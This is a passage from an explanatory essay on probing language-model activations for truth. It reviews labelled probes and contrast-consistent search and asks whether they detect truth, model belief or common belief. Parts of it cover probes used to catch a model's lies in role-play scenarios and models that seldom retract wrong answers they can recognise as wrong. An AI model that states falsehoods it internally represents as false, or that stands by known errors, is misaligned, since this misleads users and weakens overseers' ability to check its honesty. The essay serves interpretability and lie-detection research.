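| Cities and negated cities, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text, mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mass-mean direction from city sentences almost completely reversed the 13B model's answers about Spanish words. This shows that the direction affects the model's answers, and sentence form is again an unlikely explanation. The result is weaker evidence against text likelihood, because the mass-mean direction from the likely and unlikely passages also had a large effect, even though probes fitted to those passages classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this, but suggest that the close link between likelihood and truth in the translations may contribute.

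The intervention cannot separate truth from common belief either. In the two-number example, the direction from the average false statement to the average true one is (2, 4). Adding it to (−1, −2) gives (1, 2), which changes both T and B. The model's answer would therefore change whichever of the two numbers its later layers used.

### Separating truth from "not"

*Truth is Universal* (2024) explains why probes fitted only to affirmative sentences fail on negated ones. Its model of an activation has the same structure as the two-number example:

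h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P.

The vector μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences but from true to false in negated ones. The product τp is +1 when the sentence is true with any "not" removed, so t_P tracks something like whether the things the sentence names are associated, as Paris and France are.

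In affirmative sentences p is always +1, so a probe fitted to them finds t_G + t_P. A true negated sentence lies at t_G − t_P from its topic average, and the probe gives it

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The calculation is the same as for believed falsehoods, with polarity in place of belief. If the two directions are equally strong, the total is zero and the probe performs at chance.

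The remedy was to train on negated sentences as well and estimate both directions, t_G and t_P, by least squares. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, t_G then separated true from false sentences with an AUC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated sentences, while t_P had an AUC near 1 on affirmative sentences and near 0 on negated ones. A classifier based on t_G reached 93.9% accuracy on topics absent from its training data. Logistic regression reached 94.6% with the same training sentences, so most of the improvement came from the sentences rather than the classifier. The t_G classifier did better than logistic regression on "and" and "or" sentences, and it was only a few percentage points less accurate in German than in English.

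These results rule out polarity and most of sentence form as explanations of what t_G captures, but t_G could still contain common belief. Suppose the equation had a further term, β·t_B, where β is +1 for statements people believe and −1 for those they reject. In these datasets, β = τ for almost every sentence, including negated ones, so least squares would return t_G + t_B as the general truth direction. To separate the two vectors, the training data would need false statements that people believe, just as separating t_G from t_P required negated sentences.

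Common belief could explain little of the probes' success in one of the paper's tests, which puts the model in role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house that has termites, and checks whether probes can distinguish its lies from its truthful replies. There is no popular opinion about whether this imaginary house has termites. The special classifier was 94% accurate on 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies, and a mass-mean probe was 90% accurate. But each scenario came in a version that encouraged lying and one that did not, and most of the lies presumably came from the first, so a probe could have done well by detecting the difference between the prompts.

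### Logical forms and question answering

Bao and colleagues repeated the negation test in 2025 with eight Llama models. They fitted probes to affirmative sentences on six topics and tested each probe on the negated sentences for its topic. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low threshold, since chance gives 0.5. By this standard, the probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The four kinds of probe gave similar results in the more capable models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the models rather than to the method of fitting.

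They then fitted probes in Llama-3.1-8B to simple sentences, both affirmative and negated. These probes also worked on pairs of sentences joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" on three topics. They transferred to questions with proposed answers, including exam questions in 57 subjects from MMLU and trivia questions from TriviaQA. On MMLU, they generally did better than probes fitted to MMLU itself. Giving three of the five worked examples in the prompt wrong answers made almost no difference.

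The probe's transfer to questions shows that it isn't tied to declarative sentences. Like the obscure cities, the expert questions in MMLU leave little popular opinion for a probe to detect, but neither test rules out a probe that detects agreement with human-written text.

The probe's accuracy falls when the model itself generates the wrong answers. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama-3.1-8B, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. The probe may be unreliable on these questions, or the model may represent many of its own mistakes as true.

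### The effect of context

If a probe detected a fixed record of popular opinion, it would give a sentence the same score in every context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by placing related sentences before the one being scored. In one dataset, the model reads that four children are playing in some water, and the probe scores the claim that the children are wet. In another, facts such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" come before an answer to a school science question.

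On the science questions, Schouten and colleagues fitted a logistic-regression probe in Llama-2-7B without any preceding facts. Its average score was 0.50 for answers shown alone, 0.78 after facts that supported the answer and 0.24 after facts that contradicted it, so the probe responds to what the surrounding text implies. Popular opinion explains little in the picture dataset, because people have no shared opinion about whether the children in an unseen picture are wet. However, the wording of a claim in that dataset often reveals its label, which is a known flaw. One probe fitted without labels still reached 63% when it ignored the preceding description.

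Irrelevant text also affected the scores. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the letters of the facts with random characters, the logistic-regression probe's scores moved 1.04 times as far on average, in either direction, as they had with the original facts. Unrelated facts moved them 0.90 times as far. Fitting the probe with facts present reduced these figures to 0.52 and 0.58. Because random characters shifted the scores, the scores cannot measure truth alone.

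Ravfogel and colleagues propose that models represent truth because true statements tend to appear together in text. If they are right, the preceding sentence would affect a statement's probe score even if it had no logical bearing on that statement.

In some prompts, Schouten and colleagues also described a fact as "incorrect". A model could rely on that description or on its own estimate of the fact. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the version trained to follow instructions relied on the description more than the original version did. A probe may therefore track what the current text asserts, even where this conflicts with what the model learned in training. Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that a model's beliefs are difficult to separate from commonly held ones.

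Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how a relevant passage changes the truth direction. They prompted four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute the same statement, with and without the passage. They defined the statement's "truth vector" as the activation for the true response minus the activation for the false one. The vectors with and without the passage were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned in the middle layers, but they never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

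These angles cannot distinguish truth from common belief. If a statement's label changed from true to false, both of its vectors would reverse, but their lengths and the angle between them would stay the same. Adarsh and colleagues would have obtained the same measurements if every label had followed popular opinion.

### Answers the model gets wrong

A probe that detected truth itself would give a low score to a false answer even when the model was committed to it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested this with wrong answers that the models should have been able to recognise as wrong. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer Hillary Clinton. Yang and Jia kept such an answer only if the model gave a different birthplace when asked separately where she was born. They then let the model continue writing to see whether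 it would retract the answer.

The models rarely retracted wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers to questions of this kind, and Olmo2-7B retracted 1.5% of its wrong answers to questions about the children of lesser-known parents.

Yang and Jia fitted linear probes to correct and incorrect answers from three other question sets, none of which involved retraction. The probes predicted whether a model would retract its own answer much better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. They gave many false answers high scores, and the model usually did not retract those answers. Yang and Jia conclude that the probes measure what the model believes at that moment.

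They also shifted the activations at the end of an answer along the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers. Shifting them towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, including correct ones. Shifting them towards "correct" reduced retractions almost to zero.

This is good evidence that the direction affects whether a model stands by its answer, but it is less clear that it represents belief. The model's answers to the separate questions are also evidence of what it believes, and they contradict the probe. Either the model's belief changes with the context or the probe measures something narrower, such as commitment to an answer the model has just given. The fitting data may also contribute to the mismatch, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong answers in them, whereas the tested models produced their own. A probe that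 had learned to recognise GPT-4-turbo's mistakes might miss those of the tested models. Text likelihood is another possible explanation, since a model assigns high probability to its own answers. However, Yang and Jia found that the model's uncertainty predicted retraction much less well than the probe did.

Yang and Jia collected errors that models make, without checking how many people share them. Some people may share the error that Hillary Clinton was born in New York, since she represented it in the Senate. For most of the other questions, people would have no answer in mind. The experiment separates truth from the model's current stance, but it doesn't separate that stance from common belief.

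### The readings that survive

Text likelihood and sentence form cannot fully explain why the probes work on negated sentences, other topics and questions, although either may still influence the scores. Truth independent of the model's own view is also a poor explanation, given how the probes score the model's mistakes. Model belief explains most of the results if that belief can change with context. A fixed record of popular opinion explains them poorly, because the probes also work on obscure facts and on claims whose truth depends entirely on the preceding text.

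Transfer tests do not rule out that a probe detects a form of common belief. The model could estimate what an informed reader of the text would conclude, as the human simulator does. This estimate would change with context and extend to facts that few people know.

The probe could also combine truth or model belief with popular opinion. In the two-number example, a statement on which people have no opinion has B = 0, so its activation is (1, 0) if it is true and (−1, 0) if it is false. The direction (2, 4) classifies both correctly, giving them +2 and −2. But it also gives +6 to the false but widely believed claim that red makes bulls angry, wrongly classifying it as true. Success on obscure facts and invented scenarios is therefore evidence that a probe responds to something besides popular opinion, but not that it ignores popular opinion where one exists.

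## How contrast-consistent search works and how it was tested

A labelled probe can pick up common belief if its labels contain popular errors, or if truth and belief agree on nearly every training statement. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) removes the first problem because it fits a probe without labels. Burns and colleagues designed it with questions in mind that people can't answer reliably, where correct labels would be hard to get. Instead of labels, they used a logical property of truth, which is that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear-cut question. They expected few other features in a language model to have this property. But common belief usually has it too, because people who believe a statement generally reject its negation.

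### From a contrast pair to an answer

The first step is to write each question twice, once with each answer. "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" becomes one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". For a film review, the two endings are "positive" and "negative". Nobody has to label the right ending, although *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the method still needs data with clear positive and negative cases.

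The model then processes both texts, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each. The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the difference caused by the endings, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.

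Suppose one number in the activation is raised by 5 when the text ends in "Yes" and lowered by 5 when it ends in "No". It is also raised by 1 when the answer is correct and lowered by 1 when it is wrong. The number is then 6 for a correct "Yes", 4 for a wrong "Yes", −4 for a correct "No" and −6 for a wrong "No". If "Yes" is correct for half the questions, the "Yes" texts average 5 and the "No" texts average −5. Subtracting each group's average from the values in that group leaves +1 for every correct answer and −1 for every wrong one.

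This works less well if one answer is right much more often than the other. If "Yes" is right for 90% of the questions, the averages become 5.8 and −5.8, and on the questions where "Yes" is right, the correct and wrong answers end up at +0.2 and −0.2. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Angsten and Hays, 2023) found that such an imbalance can make CCS fail. All the original experiments used datasets with equal numbers of each answer, and someone had to know the right answers to balance the datasets.

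Next, the researcher fits a linear probe to the adjusted activations. It gives a score p⁺ to the "Yes" text and p⁻ to the "No" text, and the fitting procedure looks for weights that make the sum of two losses small, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first loss is zero if the two scores add up to 1. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, it is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The second loss is the square of the smaller score, which here is 0.2² = 0.04, so the total is 0.05. The table gives the losses for other pairs of scores.

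| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The method needs both losses because a probe could bring the consistency loss alone to zero by giving 0.5 to everything, or the confidence loss alone to zero by giving 0 to everything. Burns and colleagues fit the probe ten times from random starting weights and keep the version with the lowest total loss, which again requires no labels.

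To answer a question, they average the two estimates that "Yes" is right:

½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] = ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85.

This is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes".

### Settling which end is "true"

The first two rows of the table have the same loss but give opposite answers. CCS sorts the answers into two groups, but the loss does not indicate which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues compared the predictions with the human labels and reported the accuracy of whichever reading matched better. If a probe agreed with the labels 30% of the time, they would reverse all its answers and report 70%, so the lowest possible result is 50%.

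"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" describes in an appendix a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" should produce a false statement. The group that contains the joined statement is then the false one. The method would work equally well for a probe that detects common belief, because people who accept one statement and reject the other will also reject the two joined by "and".

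### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on the ten tasks described earlier, with six models released between 2019 and 2021. They compared it with asking the model directly and taking whichever of the two answers the model gave the higher probability. They adjusted the cut-off for the direct answers so that each answer came out half the time, which raised accuracy by about four points. They also fitted logistic regression using the labels, as an upper limit. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks and prompts.

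| Model | Asked directly | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 (not in the average) | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS beat the direct answers by four points on average, but by just under two points when T5 is excluded. Still, many researchers had not expected that a method using neither labels nor the model's answers could beat those answers.

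Several further tests suggested that CCS did more than copy the model's output. A probe fitted to Amazon reviews scored 71.8% on average across the tasks, about the same as probes fitted to each task separately. With one version of DeBERTa, Burns and colleagues arranged the text so that the model's output at the last token should carry little information about the answer. In that setup, CCS scored 93.7% on Amazon reviews, compared with 71.6% for the model's output.

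The researchers also tried to mislead the models by placing absurd questions and answers before the real question, such as one claiming that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped the models would imitate these and give more wrong answers while still representing the right ones. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

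Burns and colleagues report that correct answers in the added text had a similar effect, so the model may have done worse because the text was unusual rather than because it was false. CCS kept its accuracy only in the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. In the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

Context can also mislead a labelled probe. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3, an open model from Google, that it was "opposite day" and it should reverse its answers. After a few example exchanges, a labelled probe that had worked without this instruction scored false answers above true ones. They then refitted the probe with opposite-day examples included and replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness.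 The new probe's scores for general factual questions stayed roughly the same, but on questions about the model's consciousness it began scoring answers labelled false above those labelled true.

### What the original tests could not separate

None of the 2022 tests could distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects what a human would say. In eight of the ten tasks, the right answer is a human judgement, so both probes would score equally well and transfer equally well between tasks.

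In the other two, BoolQ and PIQA, common belief might be wrong on a few per cent of the questions. If the share were 3%, a probe that detected truth perfectly would score three points higher than one that detected common belief perfectly. The test sets had 400 questions each, so at an accuracy of about 71%, chance would typically shift a result by about two points. Burns and colleagues also did not separate the questions on which people tend to be wrong from the rest.

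The misleading text distinguishes a model's output from whatever CCS finds, but it doesn't show whether CCS finds truth or common belief. Hardly anyone thinks the Olympics took place on the moon, so the text should be no more likely to change a model's representation of what a sensible person would say than its representation of the truth. The DeBERTa test has the same limitation.

Collin Burns, one of the paper's two lead authors, has acknowledged that the experiments do not show that researchers can distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say, either in models of the time or in future ones. He guessed that the models of the time might represent only something very roughly like "what a human would say is true". He expected much more capable models to represent their own view as well, and has proposed further constraints for choosing between the two.

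Another reason he preferred unlabelled methods was that people can check a labelled method only on questions they can answer, and it may fail on harder ones, whereas CCS treats both kinds of question alike. If CommonClaim labels the statement about camels storing water as true, a labelled probe will learn from the error, but CCS will not because it uses no labels. Avoiding label errors doesn't stop CCS from finding common belief, though, if the model represents it prominently in its activations.

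*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) later reported results for CCS on TruthfulQA, a set of questions aimed at popular misconceptions. CCS reached 63.0%, using the best layer and the better of the two signs, compared with 90.9% for the paper's own unlabelled method. CCS did poorly on these questions, but the score does not show whether its mistakes were the popular ones, which is needed to tell a probe that detects common belief from one that simply works badly.

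### How much the consistency loss contributes

The argument that CCS finds truth depends on the consistency loss, but Burns and colleagues' own comparisons suggest that most of the method's accuracy does not come from that loss. They took the difference between the two adjusted activations in each contrast pair and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. They then classified each question by which side of zero it fell on along that direction.

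This method scored 70.1% on average, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Since guessing gives 50%, it achieved about 95% of CCS's gain over chance (20.1 points compared with 21.2). Another simple method, which looks for a direction that separates the differences into two clusters, scored 70.2%.

The similarity isn't a coincidence. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction. Subtracting the averages makes both of them zero on average, so the variance of the difference is

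Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻],

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two activations lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, credit Belrose and colleagues with this explanation. It means that principal component analysis already rewards much of what the CCS losses reward, once the contrast pairs exist. What it finds is whatever differs most between the two versions of a question.

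Schouten and Bloem also fitted CCS in Llama-2-7B with only one of its two losses at a time. On the five datasets where the full method worked well, its accuracy was between 87% and 100%. With only the confidence loss, accuracy was between 81% and 100%. With only the consistency loss, it was between 60% and 70%, and it stayed roughly in that range after they changed the fitting procedure to rule out probes that give 0.5 to everything.

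They explain this by how much the activations vary along different directions. A direction along which activations hardly vary gives scores near 0.5 for both texts, so the scores add up to about 1 whatever the direction represents. The confidence loss favours directions along which activations vary a lot, and in these datasets one of those directions usually separates right answers from wrong ones. The success of CCS therefore depends less on the logical property of truth that motivated it than on how much activations vary along that direction. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows et al., 2023) replaced both losses with a different one and obtained a very similar probe with one setting and, tentatively, a more accurate one with another.

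In some datasets, the feature that differs most is something other than truth. In COPA, one of the original ten tasks, the model must choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Schouten and Bloem tested CCS on COPA and found an average accuracy of 59%, measured at the answer token. They also used a related method that returns several directions, ordered by how strongly they contrast, and looked at the examples at the two extremes of the first direction. That direction separated bad events ("His guests went hungry") from good ones ("His guests were gracious"). The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

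### Random probes and repeated directions

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested how special the CCS direction is. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy.

Roger first measured the accuracy of probes with random weights, which averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. Choosing the better of the two signs explains only a little of this, since coin-flip answers to 400 questions would average about 52% after that choice. The rest must come from the activations, which separate right and wrong answers so strongly that even an arbitrary direction captures some of the difference. He concluded that researchers should compare CCS with random probes rather than with 50% accuracy.

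Burns accepted the point about the baseline but disputed how Roger described the gap. Going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors to a fifth, which he considered a large margin. He also doubted that random probes would do so well with most models and datasets, since UnifiedQA's developers had trained it specifically to answer questions.

In his second test, Roger looked for other directions that work as well. After fitting one CCS probe, he fitted another whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on up to twenty. Accuracy fell only slightly. In UnifiedQA, with all the datasets combined, it was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second. He inferred that a model has many truth-like features and that picking out its beliefs among them could be hard.

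Burns replied that twenty directions need not be twenty different features. If true and false answers form two well-separated clusters, many boundaries can divide them and all give the same answers. Suppose every true answer had the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate would then classify perfectly by itself, although the activations only distinguish true from false. Burns cared about whether the probes disagree on any question.

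Roger had another result that seemed to support this reply. He removed a single direction from the activations, the difference between the average true and average false activation. Both CCS and logistic regression then fell to about 50% accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. Other commenters objected that removing the difference of means tends to make linear classifiers fail on many kinds of data, whatever the data represent.

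The two-number example from the previous section shows why neither test can distinguish truth from common belief when the two always agree. Truth determines the first number and common belief the second, so true statements have the activation (1, 2) and false ones (−1, −2). Each number classifies every statement correctly, so Roger's procedure could find truth with one probe and common belief with the next, with equal accuracy. The difference of means is (2, 4), and removing that direction reduces every activation to zero, so the model appears to represent one feature even though it represents two. Only statements on which truth and common belief disagree can separate the two features.

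Roger also checked whether the probes satisfy the consistency requirement on questions outside their training data. A probe that gives 0.4 to every text has a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, the lowest possible for a constant score. CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on the new questions, because they often scored both answers as true or both as false. Their final answers could still be right. If a probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", its loss is 1.62, but the average of 1 and 1 − 0.9 is 0.55, which is above 0.5, so its answer is "Yes".

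This weakens the original argument, since a probe that calls both answers true lacks the property that was supposed to identify truth. Burns agreed that a figure in the paper showed only training data, and said the paper would make that clear. He considered the loss much less important than accuracy, because he saw CCS as a way to sort questions into two groups, and researchers can always include the questions they care about in the unlabelled training data. He agreed with Roger that nobody yet knew whether the feature corresponds to a model's beliefs, and doubted that current models had beliefs in any deep sense.

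### Negated statements and the limits of consistency

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested labelled probes and CCS on LLaMA-30B. They trained the labelled probes on Azaria and Mitchell's affirmative sentences, leaving out one topic, and tested them on negated sentences from that topic, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Across the three layers they tried, accuracy was 37–41% on scientific facts and 43–56% on companies. Adding the affirmative versions of the test sentences and negated sentences from the other topic to the training data raised accuracy to 53–63%.

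This test of CCS used a plain sentence and its negation as each contrast pair. This is close to the idea behind the method but differs from most of the original experiments, which changed only the proposed answer. The linear probes satisfied the two losses almost perfectly, reaching a loss between 0.002 and 0.004, but their accuracy was only 53% to 56%, so the feature they had learned had almost nothing to do with truth.

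Levinstein and Herrmann also fitted small neural networks, which can detect patterns that a linear probe can't. In two of the three layers, these networks detected negation, giving one score to plain sentences and the opposite score to negated ones. This keeps both losses low, since each pair contains one sentence of each kind. Subtracting the averages was meant to prevent this, and it does stop a linear probe from giving the two kinds different average scores. But a neural network can still tell them apart by other differences, such as how the numbers vary together.

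Despite these failures, CCS can work on simple factual sentences. Schouten and Bloem later applied it to a middle layer of Llama-2-7B and measured 99% accuracy on statements about cities. Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, and Roger found that late layers can be a poor choice. When he added "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate in GPT-J's last layer but did better eight layers earlier.

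Levinstein and Herrmann's other argument does not depend on the choice of layer. They point out that consistency can't identify truth, because other properties are consistent as well. For any statement x and any property P, the laws of probability require that

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

A probe could give a statement the probability that most people believe it, and give its negation the probability that most people don't believe the original statement. The two would always add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that CCS might find the property "true and commonly believed", or simply "believed by most people".

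One of these two candidates does better than the other if the probe has to apply the same property to both sentences. The table gives the scores of four perfect probes, each of which detects one property, for "The colour red makes bulls angry" and "The colour red does not make bulls angry".

| What the probe detects | Red makes bulls angry | Red does not make bulls angry | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
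| True | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Commonly believed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True and commonly believed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True or commonly believed | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The mixed properties are inconsistent on this pair, so CCS would penalise them. But with tie-breaking statements in only 1% of the pairs, the penalty would add just 0.01 or 0.02 to the average loss. Common belief by itself incurs no penalty. On the bull statement, it gives the opposite answer from truth but passes the test equally well.

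A probe that detects only what most people believe would give a low score to both an obscure fact and its negation. Its loss on that pair would be about 1, which would distinguish it from a probe that detects truth. The human simulator would avoid this high loss, because a human judge who has to choose will accept one answer and reject the other on every question. Its loss can be as low as that of a probe that detects truth, even on the questions the judge gets wrong.

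## Why unsupervised methods find the most prominent feature

A probe that copies a human judge's answers can satisfy the two CCS losses as well as a probe that detects truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved more generally, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, that for every possible way of answering a set of yes-no questions, some probe gives those answers with the lowest possible loss. The loss therefore can't explain why CCS often finds the right answers. The researchers' explanation is that CCS and simpler unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. They tested this by adding prominent features to the text.

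### Any yes-or-no feature can reach zero loss

Their first theorem covers any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Consider a probe that gives the score p⁺ = h to the text ending in "Yes" and p⁻ = 1 − h to the text ending in "No". Its losses are

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0.

Because h is either 0 or 1, the smaller of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero. The probe's final answer is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, which means "Yes" wherever the feature is 1.

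The calculation works whatever h stands for. For example, h could be 1 when the right answer is "Yes", when most people would answer "Yes", or when the question has an even number of letters. For "Does the colour red make bulls angry?", h is 0 if it stands for truth and 1 if it stands for common belief, and the loss is zero either way. A set of 400 questions has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns of answers, and each has a probe with zero loss.

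The second theorem covers imperfect probes. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", so its answer is "Yes". Replacing each score with one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The consistency loss is 0.01 both times. The original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.01 in both cases. (Exchanging the two scores would also reverse the answer, and it leaves even the original loss unchanged.)

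Reversing a probe's answers on any set of questions leaves its loss exactly the same. For example, reversing a truth probe's answer on every question that most people get wrong would turn it into a probe for common belief.

### What a linear probe can pick up

The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express an arbitrary feature. A linear probe can apply a feature to new questions only if the model represents that feature along some direction, and a model is unlikely to have a direction for an arbitrary feature such as whether a question has an even number of letters.

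Common belief is a much more plausible candidate. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and even superstitions, because these help predict internet text. In a discussion post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that defenders of the method should bear the burden of proof, since nobody has shown that a linear probe should find knowledge rather than one of many other things.

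Which feature a linear probe finds, among those it can express, depends on inductive biases, which are the tendencies of the model, the prompt and the fitting procedure to favour some solutions over others. In a 2024 interview for the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan suggested that the truth of a sentence's claim might well be the most prominent feature, because the claim makes up most of the sentence's content. Vikrant Varma, one of the paper's lead authors, agreed that this could hold for simple statements, but was less confident about a false statement that Republicans accept and Democrats reject, in a text that suggests a Republican author. In that case, the model might represent the Republican view more prominently than the truth.

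### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with two simpler methods that use the differences within contrast pairs, principal component analysis and k-means clustering. They tested the methods on Chinchilla-70B (a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They used three of the original ten datasets: film reviews from IMDB, yes-no questions from BoolQ, and topics from DBpedia. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which for CCS means 50 different sets of starting weights.

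In the first experiment, the researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the other half, using the same word for both texts in a pair. All three methods classified the reviews well without the added words, but accuracy in Chinchilla-70B fell to about 50% with them. Principal component analysis and k-means separated the reviews by the added word instead, and many of the 50 CCS probes did so perfectly.

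Other CCS probes tracked neither the review nor the added word, and Varma told Filan that he didn't know what they had picked up. Burns and colleagues had kept only the probe with the lowest loss out of ten. This would probably not have helped here, since Varma thought the probes with lower loss were the ones that tracked the added word.

The information about the reviews was still in the activations, since logistic regression with labels could recover it. Prominence also explains why the result varied between datasets. On DBpedia, the right answer was more prominent in Chinchilla-70B than the added word. Principal component analysis and k-means found the right answer there, while CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the added word. The added word affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other two models, although some of its CCS probes still learned it.

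A reader of the discussion post asked how CCS could learn the word. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a probe for "Banana" would give them the same score, which the consistency loss penalises. Farquhar and colleagues replied that the probe detects a combination of the word and the proposed answer. For example, it might give a high score to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and a low score to the other two combinations. Correctness also depends on a combination, that of the review and the proposed answer, because "positive" is right for a good review and "negative" is right for a bad one. Subtracting the average activation for each answer removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" but leaves both combinations.

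A weighted sum of "ends in positive" and "contains Banana" can't produce this combination, so the model itself must represent it along a separate direction. The reader found it hard to believe that language models generally do this. The reply was that a model with one direction for each of two properties and a third for their combination can calculate any yes-or-no function of the two, though this was not a claim that models always represent the combination. Laurito and colleagues cite later experiments by Samuel Marks as evidence that models do represent such combinations. The polarity-sensitive direction in *Truth is Universal* is another example, since it combines whether a sentence is true with whether it contains "not".

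### An opinion stated in the text

Real data would not contain "Banana" and "Shed", so the second experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and added, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." It then gave the review, followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. It ended with the question "What do you think?" and the reply "I think it is", completed with one of the two answers. In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a short talk about the work, Varma (2024) stresses that Alice's opinion was uncorrelated with the review.

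In Chinchilla-70B, CCS and the two simpler methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and did poorly on the review itself. The same happened at every layer Farquhar and colleagues tried. Results were similar for T5-11B after a single mention of the opinion. For T5-FLAN-XXL, they had to state the opinion five times, with sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive", and even then only some of the CCS probes predicted it.

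Of the paper's experiments, this one most resembles a conflict between truth and popular opinion, because the prompt presents Alice's view as one that everyone shares. But the result has at least two other explanations. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether "positive" or "negative" is repeated or followed by its opposite. Varma also told Filan that the probe may be detecting the token the model is about to predict. If everyone copies Alice, the most likely way to finish "I think it is" is with Alice's answer, so this probe could be detecting text likelihood rather than anyone's belief.

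### An opinion the model has to infer

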